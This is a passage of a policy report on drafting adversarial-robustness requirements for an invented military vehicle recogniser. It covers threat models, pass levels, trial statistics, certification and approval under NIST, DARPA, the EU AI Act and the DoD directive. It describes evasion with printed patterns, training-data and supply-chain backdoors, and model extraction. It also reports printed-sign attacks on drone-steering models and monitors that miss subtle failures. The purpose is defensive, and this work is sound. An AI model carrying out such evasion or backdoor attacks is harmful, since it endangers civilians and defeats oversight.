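The control on quality metrics, which the outline links to evasion, comes closest to setting a pass level. Under it, organisations should not deploy a model unless it meets "organization-defined quality metrics". This is firmer than Article 15, because the organisation has to define the metrics before deployment. In a weapons contract the buyer should set the numbers, since a supplier could choose ones that its product already meets.

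The two worked cases in the outline are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. NIST also assumes that a security failure would have a "moderate" impact, a rating that would not suit a weapon that misidentifies buses. NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays.

The work is behind schedule. NIST planned a public draft on predictive AI by June 2026 and the complete series in 2027. As of its 20 October update, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, listed nothing newer than the January outline.

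In a separate project, NIST is applying its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It gives voluntary guidance on priorities, while the overlays are meant to help with implementation. Participants at a January 2026 workshop called for a consistent AI taxonomy (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST had published its taxonomy ten months earlier, so a drafter cannot assume that suppliers already share its vocabulary. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists working sessions in April and May and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

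On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor to the taxonomy, which is open for comment until 18 December. According to the announcement by NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and adds an index of attacks on them. Until NIST finishes it, the 2025 edition is safer to cite.

The new titles use "SI" ("Super Intelligence") because a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to stop using "AI". The order does not require changes to existing contracts, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. A new contract that cites both old and new NIST documents should state that the two terms mean the same thing.

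### Naming attacks or describing the attacker's means

A requirement can name the attacks it covers, such as projected gradient descent or a backdoor with a fixed patch. The supplier then knows what to test and can price the work, and two laboratories that run the same attacks should get similar results. But the supplier can also train the recogniser against exactly those attacks. Better attacks have broken many published defences, so Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to test new defences against unforeseen attacks. If an unlisted pattern fools the recogniser in its first month of service, the army has a weapon it cannot use, even though the supplier met the contract.

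A requirement can instead describe what the attacker is able to do, such as cover up to 5 per cent of a vehicle's visible surface with printed material. This covers every pattern within the limit, including crude ones that researchers have not named. However, the result then depends on the test team's skill. One team may find a working pattern in a week while another finds nothing in a month, and the buyer and supplier will argue about which result counts.

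A requirement for a weapon is better based on a description of the attacker's means than on a list of attacks, because an enemy won't limit itself to the listed ones. A short list of named attacks can still set the minimum that every test team has to try.

### An outsider or someone who knows the model

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the access that ordinary users have. This reasoning fits an online image service better than a weapon in flight. An enemy on the ground sees only whether the aircraft attacks, so an attack that needed 1,000 queries could take 1,000 flights. There is therefore some basis for assuming that the attacker is an outsider, and this assumption means the developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to defend against an attacker who may never exist.

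An enemy who recovers a crashed aircraft can query its recogniser as often as they like, and may be able to read out its parameters. If the company that supplied the pre-trained model sells it to anyone, the enemy may not need the wreck, because they can buy a copy and use it to build a substitute.

White-box knowledge is the more prudent assumption for a weapon that flies over enemy territory. If the drafter wrongly assumes that the attacker is an outsider, the test results lose their value for the whole fleet once the first aircraft goes missing. Assuming that the attacker knows too much raises the price and reduces performance, but the buyer will probably notice this mistake before the weapon enters service, because no bidder can meet the limit or the recogniser misses too many undisguised targets.

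### Whether to include the supply chain

The recogniser's developer trained the supplier's model further on its own photographs, but that does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report backdoors designed to survive such training. They add that organisations may be unable to inspect a model's parameters for hidden flaws as they often can with source code. The buyer has little chance of finding a backdoor later, which is a reason for the requirement to cover the supply chain.

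One argument for leaving backdoors out of the requirement is that the developer may be unable to comply. The company that made the pre-trained model may refuse to disclose its training data, and researchers have described backdoors that are undetectable in theory. A requirement that "the model shall contain no backdoor" is as untestable as one that it "shall withstand all attacks".

A drafter can instead require checks of where each component came from, whether it matches the file its supplier published, and whether the developer's inspection method finds backdoors that the test team has planted in copies of the model. Comparing checksums would expose tampering between the supplier and the developer, but not poisoning before the supplier published the file. Without any such clause, the army would discover the gap only after a backdoor had caused an attack. The developer would then blame the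 supplier, with whom the army has no contract.

### A threat model for the vehicle recogniser

The table applies these choices to the invented recogniser, at about the level of detail that NIST uses.

| Attack | Stage | Attacker's goal | Capabilities | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with printed patterns | Deployment | Make civilian vehicles look military to the recogniser, or military ones look civilian or uncertain | Alters vehicles, but not the camera or its data | White-box, from a captured aircraft |
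| Data poisoning through the photographs | Training and retraining | The same errors, for chosen vehicles or when a trigger appears | Alters vehicles before the developer photographs them, but does not choose the labels | Grey-box |
| Model poisoning at the supplier | Before the developer's training | A backdoor that survives further training | Controls the pre-trained model, but not the developer's photographs | White-box for the pre-trained model only |
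| Model extraction | Deployment | Learn enough to prepare an evasion attack | Queries a captured aircraft without limit | Black-box at first |

The table leaves out two realistic attacks: a dishonest employee of the developer changing labels or source code, and a break-in to the developer's network. A drafter who leaves these to the security requirements should record that decision in the contract and check that those requirements cover them.

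A test team could not start work from this table, because it does not specify how much of each vehicle the attacker can alter or how many photographs the attacker can influence. The taxonomy does not give guidance on these quantities. Military intelligence may know what an opponent can print, paint and deliver, and the drafter has to turn that knowledge into numbers.

### Decoys, several sensors and jamming

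Some military methods of deception fit the taxonomy badly. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input, which suits a bus with a pattern on it, but an inflatable tank is a separate object and modifies nothing. Vassilev and colleagues count some crude disguises as evasion, including masks and wigs worn to fool an identity-checking service, so a buyer could argue that decoys belong there too. The supplier could answer that "military" is the correct label for something that looks like a tank to everybody. A requirement should mention decoys explicitly and state their correct label. A US drafter could base this on Directive 3000.09, which lists decoys as a cause of failure.

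The taxonomy discusses attacks that deceive several sensors together but does not give them their own class. Suppose the developer adds a thermal camera, expecting that a printed pattern will not fool it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, combining sources does not by itself make a model more robust, and altering one source can mislead the whole system. Researchers have also built attacks on several sources at once. For example, an enemy could put heated panels under the printed ones to fool both cameras. Adversarial training against every combination may be impractical, so the developer may have protected each camera separately. If the requirement lets testers deceive only one camera at a time, they will miss this weakness.

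The taxonomy leaves out jamming, which drowns out radio signals, because jamming does not exploit how a model learns. But jamming can still help an attack that does. Suppose the recogniser has passed its test with printed patterns at ranges of 500 to 1,500 metres, and the aircraft has separately passed a test of flying without satellite navigation. With its navigation jammed, the aircraft might drift and approach a column of patterned buses from 2,000 metres, a range at which nobody has tested the recogniser. Both test reports would be accurate, but neither would have shown that the aircraft could attack the buses. The test team can find such failures only if the requirement lets it jam the aircraft and alter the vehicles in the same trial.

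## Choosing a measure, a pass level and a number of trials

Once a threat model limits what the attacker may do, a drafter still has to decide what testers should count, how many errors to allow and how many vehicles to send past the camera. The AI Act offers little help with these choices. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 requires accuracy without clarifying the role of accuracy in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers have clearer measures, but they developed them for image datasets, not weapons.

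### Counting the cases that survive every attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a system still gets right under the worst attack the threat model allows. For N vehicles, let c(i, a) be 1 if the recogniser labels vehicle i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a).

Taking the minimum means a vehicle counts as correct only if the recogniser gets it right under every attack. The attacks include "no attack", since an enemy can always leave a vehicle alone.

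Suppose testers show the recogniser 100 vehicles under each of three attacks, and it labels 90, 85 and 80 of them correctly. The average is 85 per cent, but robust accuracy counts only the vehicles labelled correctly under all three attacks, so it depends on how much the 45 errors overlap. If the recogniser mislabels seven vehicles under two attacks and 31 under only one, it mislabels 38 different vehicles, and robust accuracy is 62 per cent. Robust accuracy could be as high as 80 per cent if the errors overlapped completely, or as low as 55 per cent if they didn't overlap at all. The three separate scores aren't enough to calculate it, so the supplier has to hand over the results for each vehicle.

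*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this scoring method, in which testers find the most damaging attack for each image and then average the results. Reporting the score under the single attack that does the most damage overall would give 80 per cent here, which still overstates robustness.

The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns into errors:

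attack success rate = (cases right without attack, wrong under attack) / (cases right without attack).

The two measures are linked by

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

If a recogniser labels 950 of 1,000 vehicles correctly and attacks make 190 of those answers wrong, the attack success rate is 20 per cent and robust accuracy is 76 per cent. A supplier who quotes only the attack success rate leaves out how often the recogniser was wrong before any attack.

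Neither measure is enough for a weapon, because both treat all errors alike. A bus labelled "uncertain" and a bus labelled "military" each count as one error. The drafter therefore needs two separate rates:

false-target rate = (civilian vehicles that any attack gets labelled "military") / (civilian vehicles tested)

missed-target rate = (military vehicles that any attack gets labelled "civilian" or "uncertain") / (military vehicles tested).

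### Single images and whole engagements

The unit of counting matters as much as the formula. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, considers a pattern that hides a moving vehicle in 99 per cent of video images. With a camera taking 30 images a second, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is frequently enough to track it.

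For an attack meant to create a false target, the arithmetic works in the attacker's favour. Suppose a pattern makes a bus look military in only 1 per cent of images, and the aircraft watches the bus for ten seconds. If errors in successive images were independent, the chance of at least one wrong label would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Successive images resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a weapon that acts on a single image is clearly at risk of attacking the bus by mistake. Requiring many matching labels in a row reduces that risk but makes it easier for a tank to escape. A rate per image is therefore almost meaningless without the rule that turns labels into attacks. Testers should count each approach to a vehicle, from first sight to the decision to attack or leave, as one trial.

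### How many trials a claim needs

Imagine that a weapon wrongly attacks in a share p of all approaches to patterned civilian vehicles. The chance that n independent trials produce no wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5 per cent and n = 59,

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

A weapon with a true failure rate of 5 per cent or more has less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. Statisticians therefore say that 59 trials without a failure support a rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate below 1 per cent takes 299 such trials. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level.

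A test that tolerates some failures has to be longer:

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials if no failure is allowed | If one is allowed | If two are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

In the earlier example, a recogniser passes if it makes no more than 4 errors among 400 civilian vehicles, an observed error rate of 1 per cent. If it makes exactly 4, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 2.3 per cent. To be that confident of a true rate below 1 per cent, the buyer could not allow any errors in 400 trials.

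Strict tests also reject good products. A recogniser with a true false-target rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted 1 per cent, would pass 299 trials without an error only about 22 per cent of the time. Its supplier would reasonably ask for a longer test that allows a few errors, and the buyer would have to weigh the cost of more trials against the risk of rejecting a sound weapon.

Suppliers can also exploit chance by repeating the test. A recogniser with a 5 per cent failure rate has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing the 59-trial test. If the supplier may take the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 39 per cent. The requirement should therefore count every attempt, including any that the supplier calls a rehearsal.

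All these figures assume independent trials. Testers who drive 20 buses past the camera 20 times each have made 400 passes, but if the recogniser misidentifies a bus once, it will probably do so again. A standard correction divides the number of passes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 400 passes are equivalent to about 38 independent trials, too few to support even the 5 per cent claim.

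Research papers often use small samples too. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated tool for testing robustness, reports that one of the tool's checks caught 11 of 12 known cases of a misleading kind of defence. That is 92 per cent, but the reported 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 64 to 100 per cent.

### Why more trials do not cover more attacks

The calculations work for conditions that testers can sample, such as vehicle types, viewing angles and light, but not for the enemy's choice of pattern, which is not random. If a recogniser makes no errors in 299 trials with the test team's pattern, that is evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such vehicles would fool it while carrying that pattern. Another 3,000 trials with the same pattern would provide no evidence about how it handles a better pattern that the team failed to find.

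Changing the kind of attack can change the score greatly. *Auto-ART* measured ten defended image classifiers against several mathematical limits on how an attacker may alter an image. The worst-case gap averaged 23.5 percentage points, so a score for one kind of alteration is a poor guide to the score for another.

A requirement therefore needs separate figures for the number of trials and the effort the team spends looking for attacks. If the team tries 30 patterns outdoors and then reports whichever did best, some of the apparent success will be due to favourable light, and the supplier can contest the result. A cleaner method is to let the team develop its patterns on practice vehicles, fix its choice for each type of vehicle, and then run the scored trials on vehicles it hasn't used before.

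### What protected models achieve today

Most published robustness scores are for two collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger pictures in 1,000 categories). In the usual test, the attacker may change every pixel, but by at most 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The standard test program, AutoAttack, combines four automated attacks.

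*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 186 protected models and gives the score of the most robust one on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for four strong ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 images. The formula above gives the values in the last column.

| Model | Photographs | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Attack success rate |
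|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |

So even these models lose at least a fifth of their correct answers to changes that people can hardly see. Reznik and colleagues also list scores under projected gradient descent alone, with 100 steps. These exceed the AutoAttack scores by 1.6 points for Swin-L and 4.3 points for ResNet-101, so the easier test overstates the weaker model's robustness by more.

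Protection also lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel argues that the size of the drop is usually unclear from research papers because they don't report an unprotected model's score for comparison. Compared with unprotected models of the same or a similar design, protected models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 categories.

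A drafter can't simply copy 62 or 75 per cent into a contract, because the vehicle recogniser chooses among three labels, not 1,000, and its attacker prints panels instead of making small changes to pixels. The recogniser can also report "uncertain", so a supplier can lower the false-target rate by requiring stronger evidence before it reports "military", but it will then miss more targets. Still, the published scores suggest that a supplier who offers 99 per cent accuracy under attack, on all vehicles and without using "uncertain", should have to provide unusually good evidence.

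A high robustness score doesn't mean that a model recognises objects the way people do, either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The models matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85 to 87 per cent of the time. The models' rate was low partly because they gave different answers for each picture, so only one could match a person's choice. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. For a weapon whose errors no person will catch, that difference is a reason to include odd-looking but recognisable vehicles in the trials as well as patterned ones.

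### Defences that failed when someone tried harder

All these scores are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the study of 13 broken defences mentioned earlier, shows how loose such limits can be. The defences were chosen from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and most added no robustness.

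The result is worrying because almost all of the 13 teams had tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Hardly any researchers did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Many of the teams, however, had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools and a close reading of each defence, and they concluded that this work cannot be automated. Most of the 13 teams would have satisfied a contract that required only "testing with adaptive attacks".

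*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of proposed and broken defences, and finds that no current defence is simultaneously scalable, provably sound and practical against the attacks that matter in use. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but its protection doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers now test defences for language models less rigorously than image researchers tested theirs ten years ago.

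*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains a further weakness in standard test programs. Some defences add spare categories to a model's list of answers. The test program searches for any answer other than the correct one, so it finds a spare category and reports success, although that answer does the defender no harm. It then stops searching for a damaging answer, which makes the defence appear far more robust than it is.

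The recogniser can label an object "uncertain", so a test program that accepts any wrong label for a bus may stop as soon as it gets that one. Testers could then report that no bus was labelled "military" when nobody had really tried to cause that error. To measure the false-target rate, the team must aim specifically for the label "military".

### What a certificate proves

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no alteration within a distance r changes the model's answer, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how hard testers tried to break the model. Certified accuracy is the share of cases that are both correct and certified to the required distance. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attack tests provide an upper limit, so a drafter with both figures knows the range in which robust accuracy lies.

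For randomised smoothing, the method that adds noise to many copies of an image, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance as

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of how often the noisy copies produce the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, turning a single black pixel white is a change of at least 1, so the certificate in this example doesn't cover that change, let alone a printed panel.

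Cullen and colleagues make the more basic objection that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Even a successful adversarial example can have one. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. All its answers would get certificates, as would those of a recogniser that labelled every vehicle "military". They add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where to search for adversarial examples, so suppliers should share them only with people they trust.

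Certificates are useful supporting evidence that a system withstands small digital changes, but they can't replace outdoor trials against printed patterns. A contract that mentions "certified robustness" should specify how large a change the certificate must cover and require that the certified labels be correct.

### Patterns outdoors

Attacks work less well in field trials than in laboratory tests. Zhang and colleagues designed patterns to defeat three systems that detect objects in overhead images, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge. When they inserted the patterns digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. They then printed patterns, attached them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet. The patterns disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve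 them.

They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are a smaller risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective methods. To work at the distances from which large surveillance aircraft watch, a pattern might have to be as big as a football field. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly finds that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, and that breaking into an AI system is often more practical for an attacker with computer access.

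The Jeep result offers only limited reassurance. The trial covered one vehicle and three detectors, two of which were not designed for desert scenes. The researchers tested only hiding and left false targets for later work. The hypothetical weapon also flies much closer to its targets than a large surveillance aircraft does. In the *ARMOR* trial mentioned earlier, a printed patch did reduce an ordinary aerial detector's confidence score for a car almost to zero.

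The pattern's effect probably depends mainly on how many pixels it fills, which varies with the lens as well as the distance. A requirement of only "500 to 1,500 metres" would let a supplier test with a wide-angle lens that blurs every pattern and later fit a zoom lens that shows them clearly. The drafter should also state the number of pixels across a vehicle.

The same report includes a test of how much secrecy protects a model. The team trained a simple classifier that labelled 73 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. An attacker who knew everything about it cut that to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18 per cent. The model was small and undefended, so the numbers won't transfer to other systems, but they are evidence against setting a lenient pass level for a recogniser on the grounds that its parameters are secret.

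A test result can quickly go out of date. In radar trials run on a computer, adding simulated metal reflectors to vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 per cent. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector on such images, its score rose to 56 per cent.

Newer systems may be easier to fool. In 2026 The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reported on research into drones and cars steered by models that process both images and text. In a simulated emergency landing, signs with misleading wording sent a drone to a crowded roof in 68.1 per cent of attempts. In a different simulation set-up the rate was 92 per cent, and attacks on a driving system succeeded in 81.8 per cent of attempts. The 24-point difference between two simulations of a similar task suggests that any rule setting a pass level should also fix the test set-up.

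### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has paid for two programmes on these problems. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) produced a public testbed, datasets and software for evaluating defences. Homeland Security News Wire's *Aiding Evaluation of Adversarial AI Defenses* described the methods then available as few and lacking rigour. The programme's manager, Bruce Draper, wanted to imitate cryptography, where open attempts to break a system improve it. GARD's tools can help a laboratory run a test, but a buyer can't learn from them what score is good enough.

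The newer programme moves testing from the laboratory to the field. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), plans two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting a week. A test team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle in one exercise and to lower the success rate of drones on missions such as reconnaissance and strikes in the other. The team may combine printed patterns, break-ins, interference with sensors and poisoned training data, which is much closer to what an enemy would do than a test of one model.

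DARPA measures the team's effectiveness with the formula

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights. If each weight is ⅓, an attack that cuts performance to 40 per cent but is slow and expensive (T = 0.9, C = 0.8) scores about 1.4, while one that leaves 90 per cent of performance intact but is quick and cheap (T = 0.1, C = 0.2) scores 2.5. The formula is meant for comparing attacks, and a buyer who used it to judge weapons could focus on the less damaging attack. Performance, time and cost are more informative when reported separately.

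DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two design choices worth copying. The experiments will vary what the team knows, from full knowledge to almost none. A buyer who did the same could see how much performance depends on keeping the design secret. The team will also need to consider effects on more than one sensor.

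As of early December 2026, DARPA doesn't appear to have published results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the 24-month schedule began in February, the first exercise will last until early 2027 and the second until late that year. Outsiders may learn little even then, because DARPA has to approve every publication and participants in the field experiments need security clearance. DARPA says the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", so a drafter can't yet derive a pass level from its work.

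### Four kinds of pass level

An absolute level, such as a false-target rate below 1 per cent, is the easiest to understand and closest to what matters for the people in the bus. A supplier can game it by having the recogniser answer "uncertain" nearly all the time, by choosing vehicles that look nothing like military ones, or by training on the test team's known patterns. A matching limit on missed targets counters the first method. Countering the other two requires the buyer to choose the vehicles and the test team to keep its patterns secret until the trials.

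A permitted drop is a limit on how far performance may fall under attack, such as 10 percentage points. It suits buyers who don't know what level is achievable, because the drop is measured from the recogniser's own score on ordinary images. But a supplier can shrink the drop by making the recogniser worse on those images. As Bunzel's comparison suggests, measuring the drop from the score of an unprotected model of the same design could remedy this. Even then, a 10-point drop could mean that the false-target rate rises from 1 to 11 per cent, so this option protects civilians poorly.

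A drafter can measure how difficult it is to attack a system successfully instead of how often attacks succeed. The requirement might be that no team finds a working pattern within 30 days, or finds one that covers less than 10 per cent of the vehicle's surface. This fits military thinking, in which an obstacle can be useful even though an enemy will eventually get past it. But the supplier benefits if the test team is slow or inexperienced, and some defences merely hide the signals that common attack software relies on, which makes an attack look difficult until somebody tries another method. Repeating an attack also takes much less effort than developing it. The enemy may spend six months on a pattern and then print a thousand copies in a day.

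The requirement to behave safely when deceived applies to the whole weapon. The recogniser will sometimes be wrong, and the aircraft must then hold fire or break off. The National Academies committee describes a suitable test for software that monitors an AI component in use. Testers make the component fail through a simulated backdoor attack and check whether the monitoring software detects it. For the aircraft, testers could feed in false "military" labels for 299 civilian vehicles and count how often it attacks.

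A monitor may recognise the crude failures testers inject but miss a subtle one. The safeguard is more convincing if the monitor uses different information from the system it checks, such as a second type of sensor or a map of roads reserved for civilian traffic. A supplier can pass the test by making the aircraft break off at the slightest doubt, so this option needs a limit on abandoned missions too.

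For the vehicle recogniser, absolute limits on false and missed targets are the best basis for passing or failing, with safe behaviour as an additional requirement. Attacker cost is more useful for deciding how much time to give the test team, and the permitted drop is more useful for diagnosing why a recogniser failed.

None of the research gives a pass level. One way to choose it is to estimate the consequences of errors. If planners expect the weapons to approach 2,000 disguised civilian vehicles during a campaign, a false-target rate of 1 per cent means about 20 attacks on them. A recogniser that passed with 4 errors in 400 trials could have a true rate of 2.3 per cent, which would mean about 46 attacks. The official who approves the pass level should see these attack figures next to the percentage.

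## Deciding who judges the evidence and when testing is repeated

A pass level has no effect unless someone has the power to declare that a system has missed it. Under the AI Act, the company that built the system usually makes that decision, although public authorities can step in later. In the US armed forces, the decision falls to a series of officials inside the department that wants the weapon. Under both arrangements, test results can also go out of date, since a recogniser that passes may fail months later against new patterns an enemy has printed to fool it.

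### Who checks a civilian system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider compiles a technical file. Annex IV of the AI Act lists its contents, including test procedures, metrics for accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity measures, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider must keep the file for ten years.

A conformity assessment then determines whether the system meets the Act's requirements. In the simpler form, internal control, the provider examines its own file and quality management and signs a declaration that they comply. In the stricter form, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a national authority, examines them instead. It can inspect the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it.

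Article 43 decides which systems get outside review:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems that don't fully follow such standards, or for which none exist | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system |
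| Other stand-alone systems, for example in employment or border control | The provider alone |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, which for riskier products is a notified body |

If the obligations applied today, a face recognition company would need an outside body to assess its product, because the harmonised standards are late and none yet covers Article 15. A company selling a vehicle recogniser to border guards would assess its own product with or without a standard. If printed patterns made that recogniser label 200 of 400 civilian vehicles as military, the company hoping to sell it would be the first to judge the result.

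The reasons for this choice are that the provider knows its system best, that few outside bodies are likely to have people who can design a good adaptive attack, and that sending every recruitment tool to an outside laboratory would be slow and expensive. These reasons are weaker for a weapon, because an army buys few types of weapon and can afford to test each one itself.

Public authorities can examine the evidence after a system is sold. The provider must monitor the system in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. National market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file and the data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can also order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. A provider that breaches its main obligations can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover,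 whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

An authority may therefore reassess a product that its provider has passed, but to fault the provider it would still have to show that the product's level of robustness was not "appropriate".

### How a US weapon gets approved

A US autonomous weapon goes through two senior reviews, with most of the testing between them. The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development begins. Breaking Defense placed this first review at the point where a programme leaves the science and technology stage. The second review comes before fielding and requires approval from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The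 Department of Defense directive counts putting a prototype into operational use as fielding, so an army can't avoid the second review by calling the weapon an experiment.

Engineers use developmental testing to find faults while they can still change the design. Operational testing then tries the weapon in conditions close to real use. For the largest programmes and others on a special list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans and judges whether the testing was rigorous enough. Congress created this office in 1983 to get an opinion separate from the officials who buy the weapons. Lawyers also review whether each weapon is consistent with the law of war, preliminarily before formal development and fully before fielding.

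In the first senior review, officials check plans to verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", such as the people in a bus, and that the planned tests cover possible enemy actions. The standard of testing has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A drafter could use this review to insist on a pass level, because a missing number is easy to spot and add while the tests are still being planned.

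By the second review, the test results are available. The officials must verify that the tests "assess" the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. This requirement sets no minimum score, so a test with 200 errors in 400 trials could still meet it. The officials could still refuse approval, because they must separately verify that safety and security features minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing them to "acceptable levels". They judge what is acceptable after they have seen the results and know how much the army has already spent.

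### Exemptions and waivers

Some weapons never reach the senior officials. The Department of Defense directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
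- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

These weapons still need tests and a legal review. The programme also has to document why it is exempt, so a reviewer can ask for the record.

The invented aircraft needs both senior reviews because its operator selects only an area. If the operator instead selected a particular formation of tanks, and the aircraft had no autonomous mode, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Selecting "any tank" would not qualify, since a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. But the definition leaves open a case described in Just Security, in which a commander sends drones after a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones may search for the individual tanks, much of the target selection depends on their recognisers.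 A bus with a printed pattern would then be in nearly as much danger from the drones as from an autonomous weapon, although no senior official had reviewed them.

The exemption also depends on how the army intends to use a weapon. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though operators use them with a human deciding before each attack. Commanders need approval to switch to a use outside the exemption. For a robustness requirement, it is safer to test what the software can do, because an order can quickly change the operating procedure.

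The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and any of the reviewing officials can request a waiver. *Breaking Defense* noted that the waiver can cover either review or both. A waiver does not extend to testing or the full legal review, which other parts of the directive require. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require officials to complete the waived review later.

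The AI Act's emergency rule is tighter. Under Article 46, an authority can let a provider deploy a system before completing its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission is temporary, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay. The authority also informs the Commission and the other member states. A military drafter could copy this almost unchanged by giving every waiver an end date and naming the tests that must be finished by then.

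In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". A friendly-fire incident on an ally's territory could lead the ally to restrict US bases or overflights, which might benefit the enemy more than the damage itself. But delaying a weapon's approval can also lead to the deaths of soldiers it would have protected.

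### What the test manuals make compulsory

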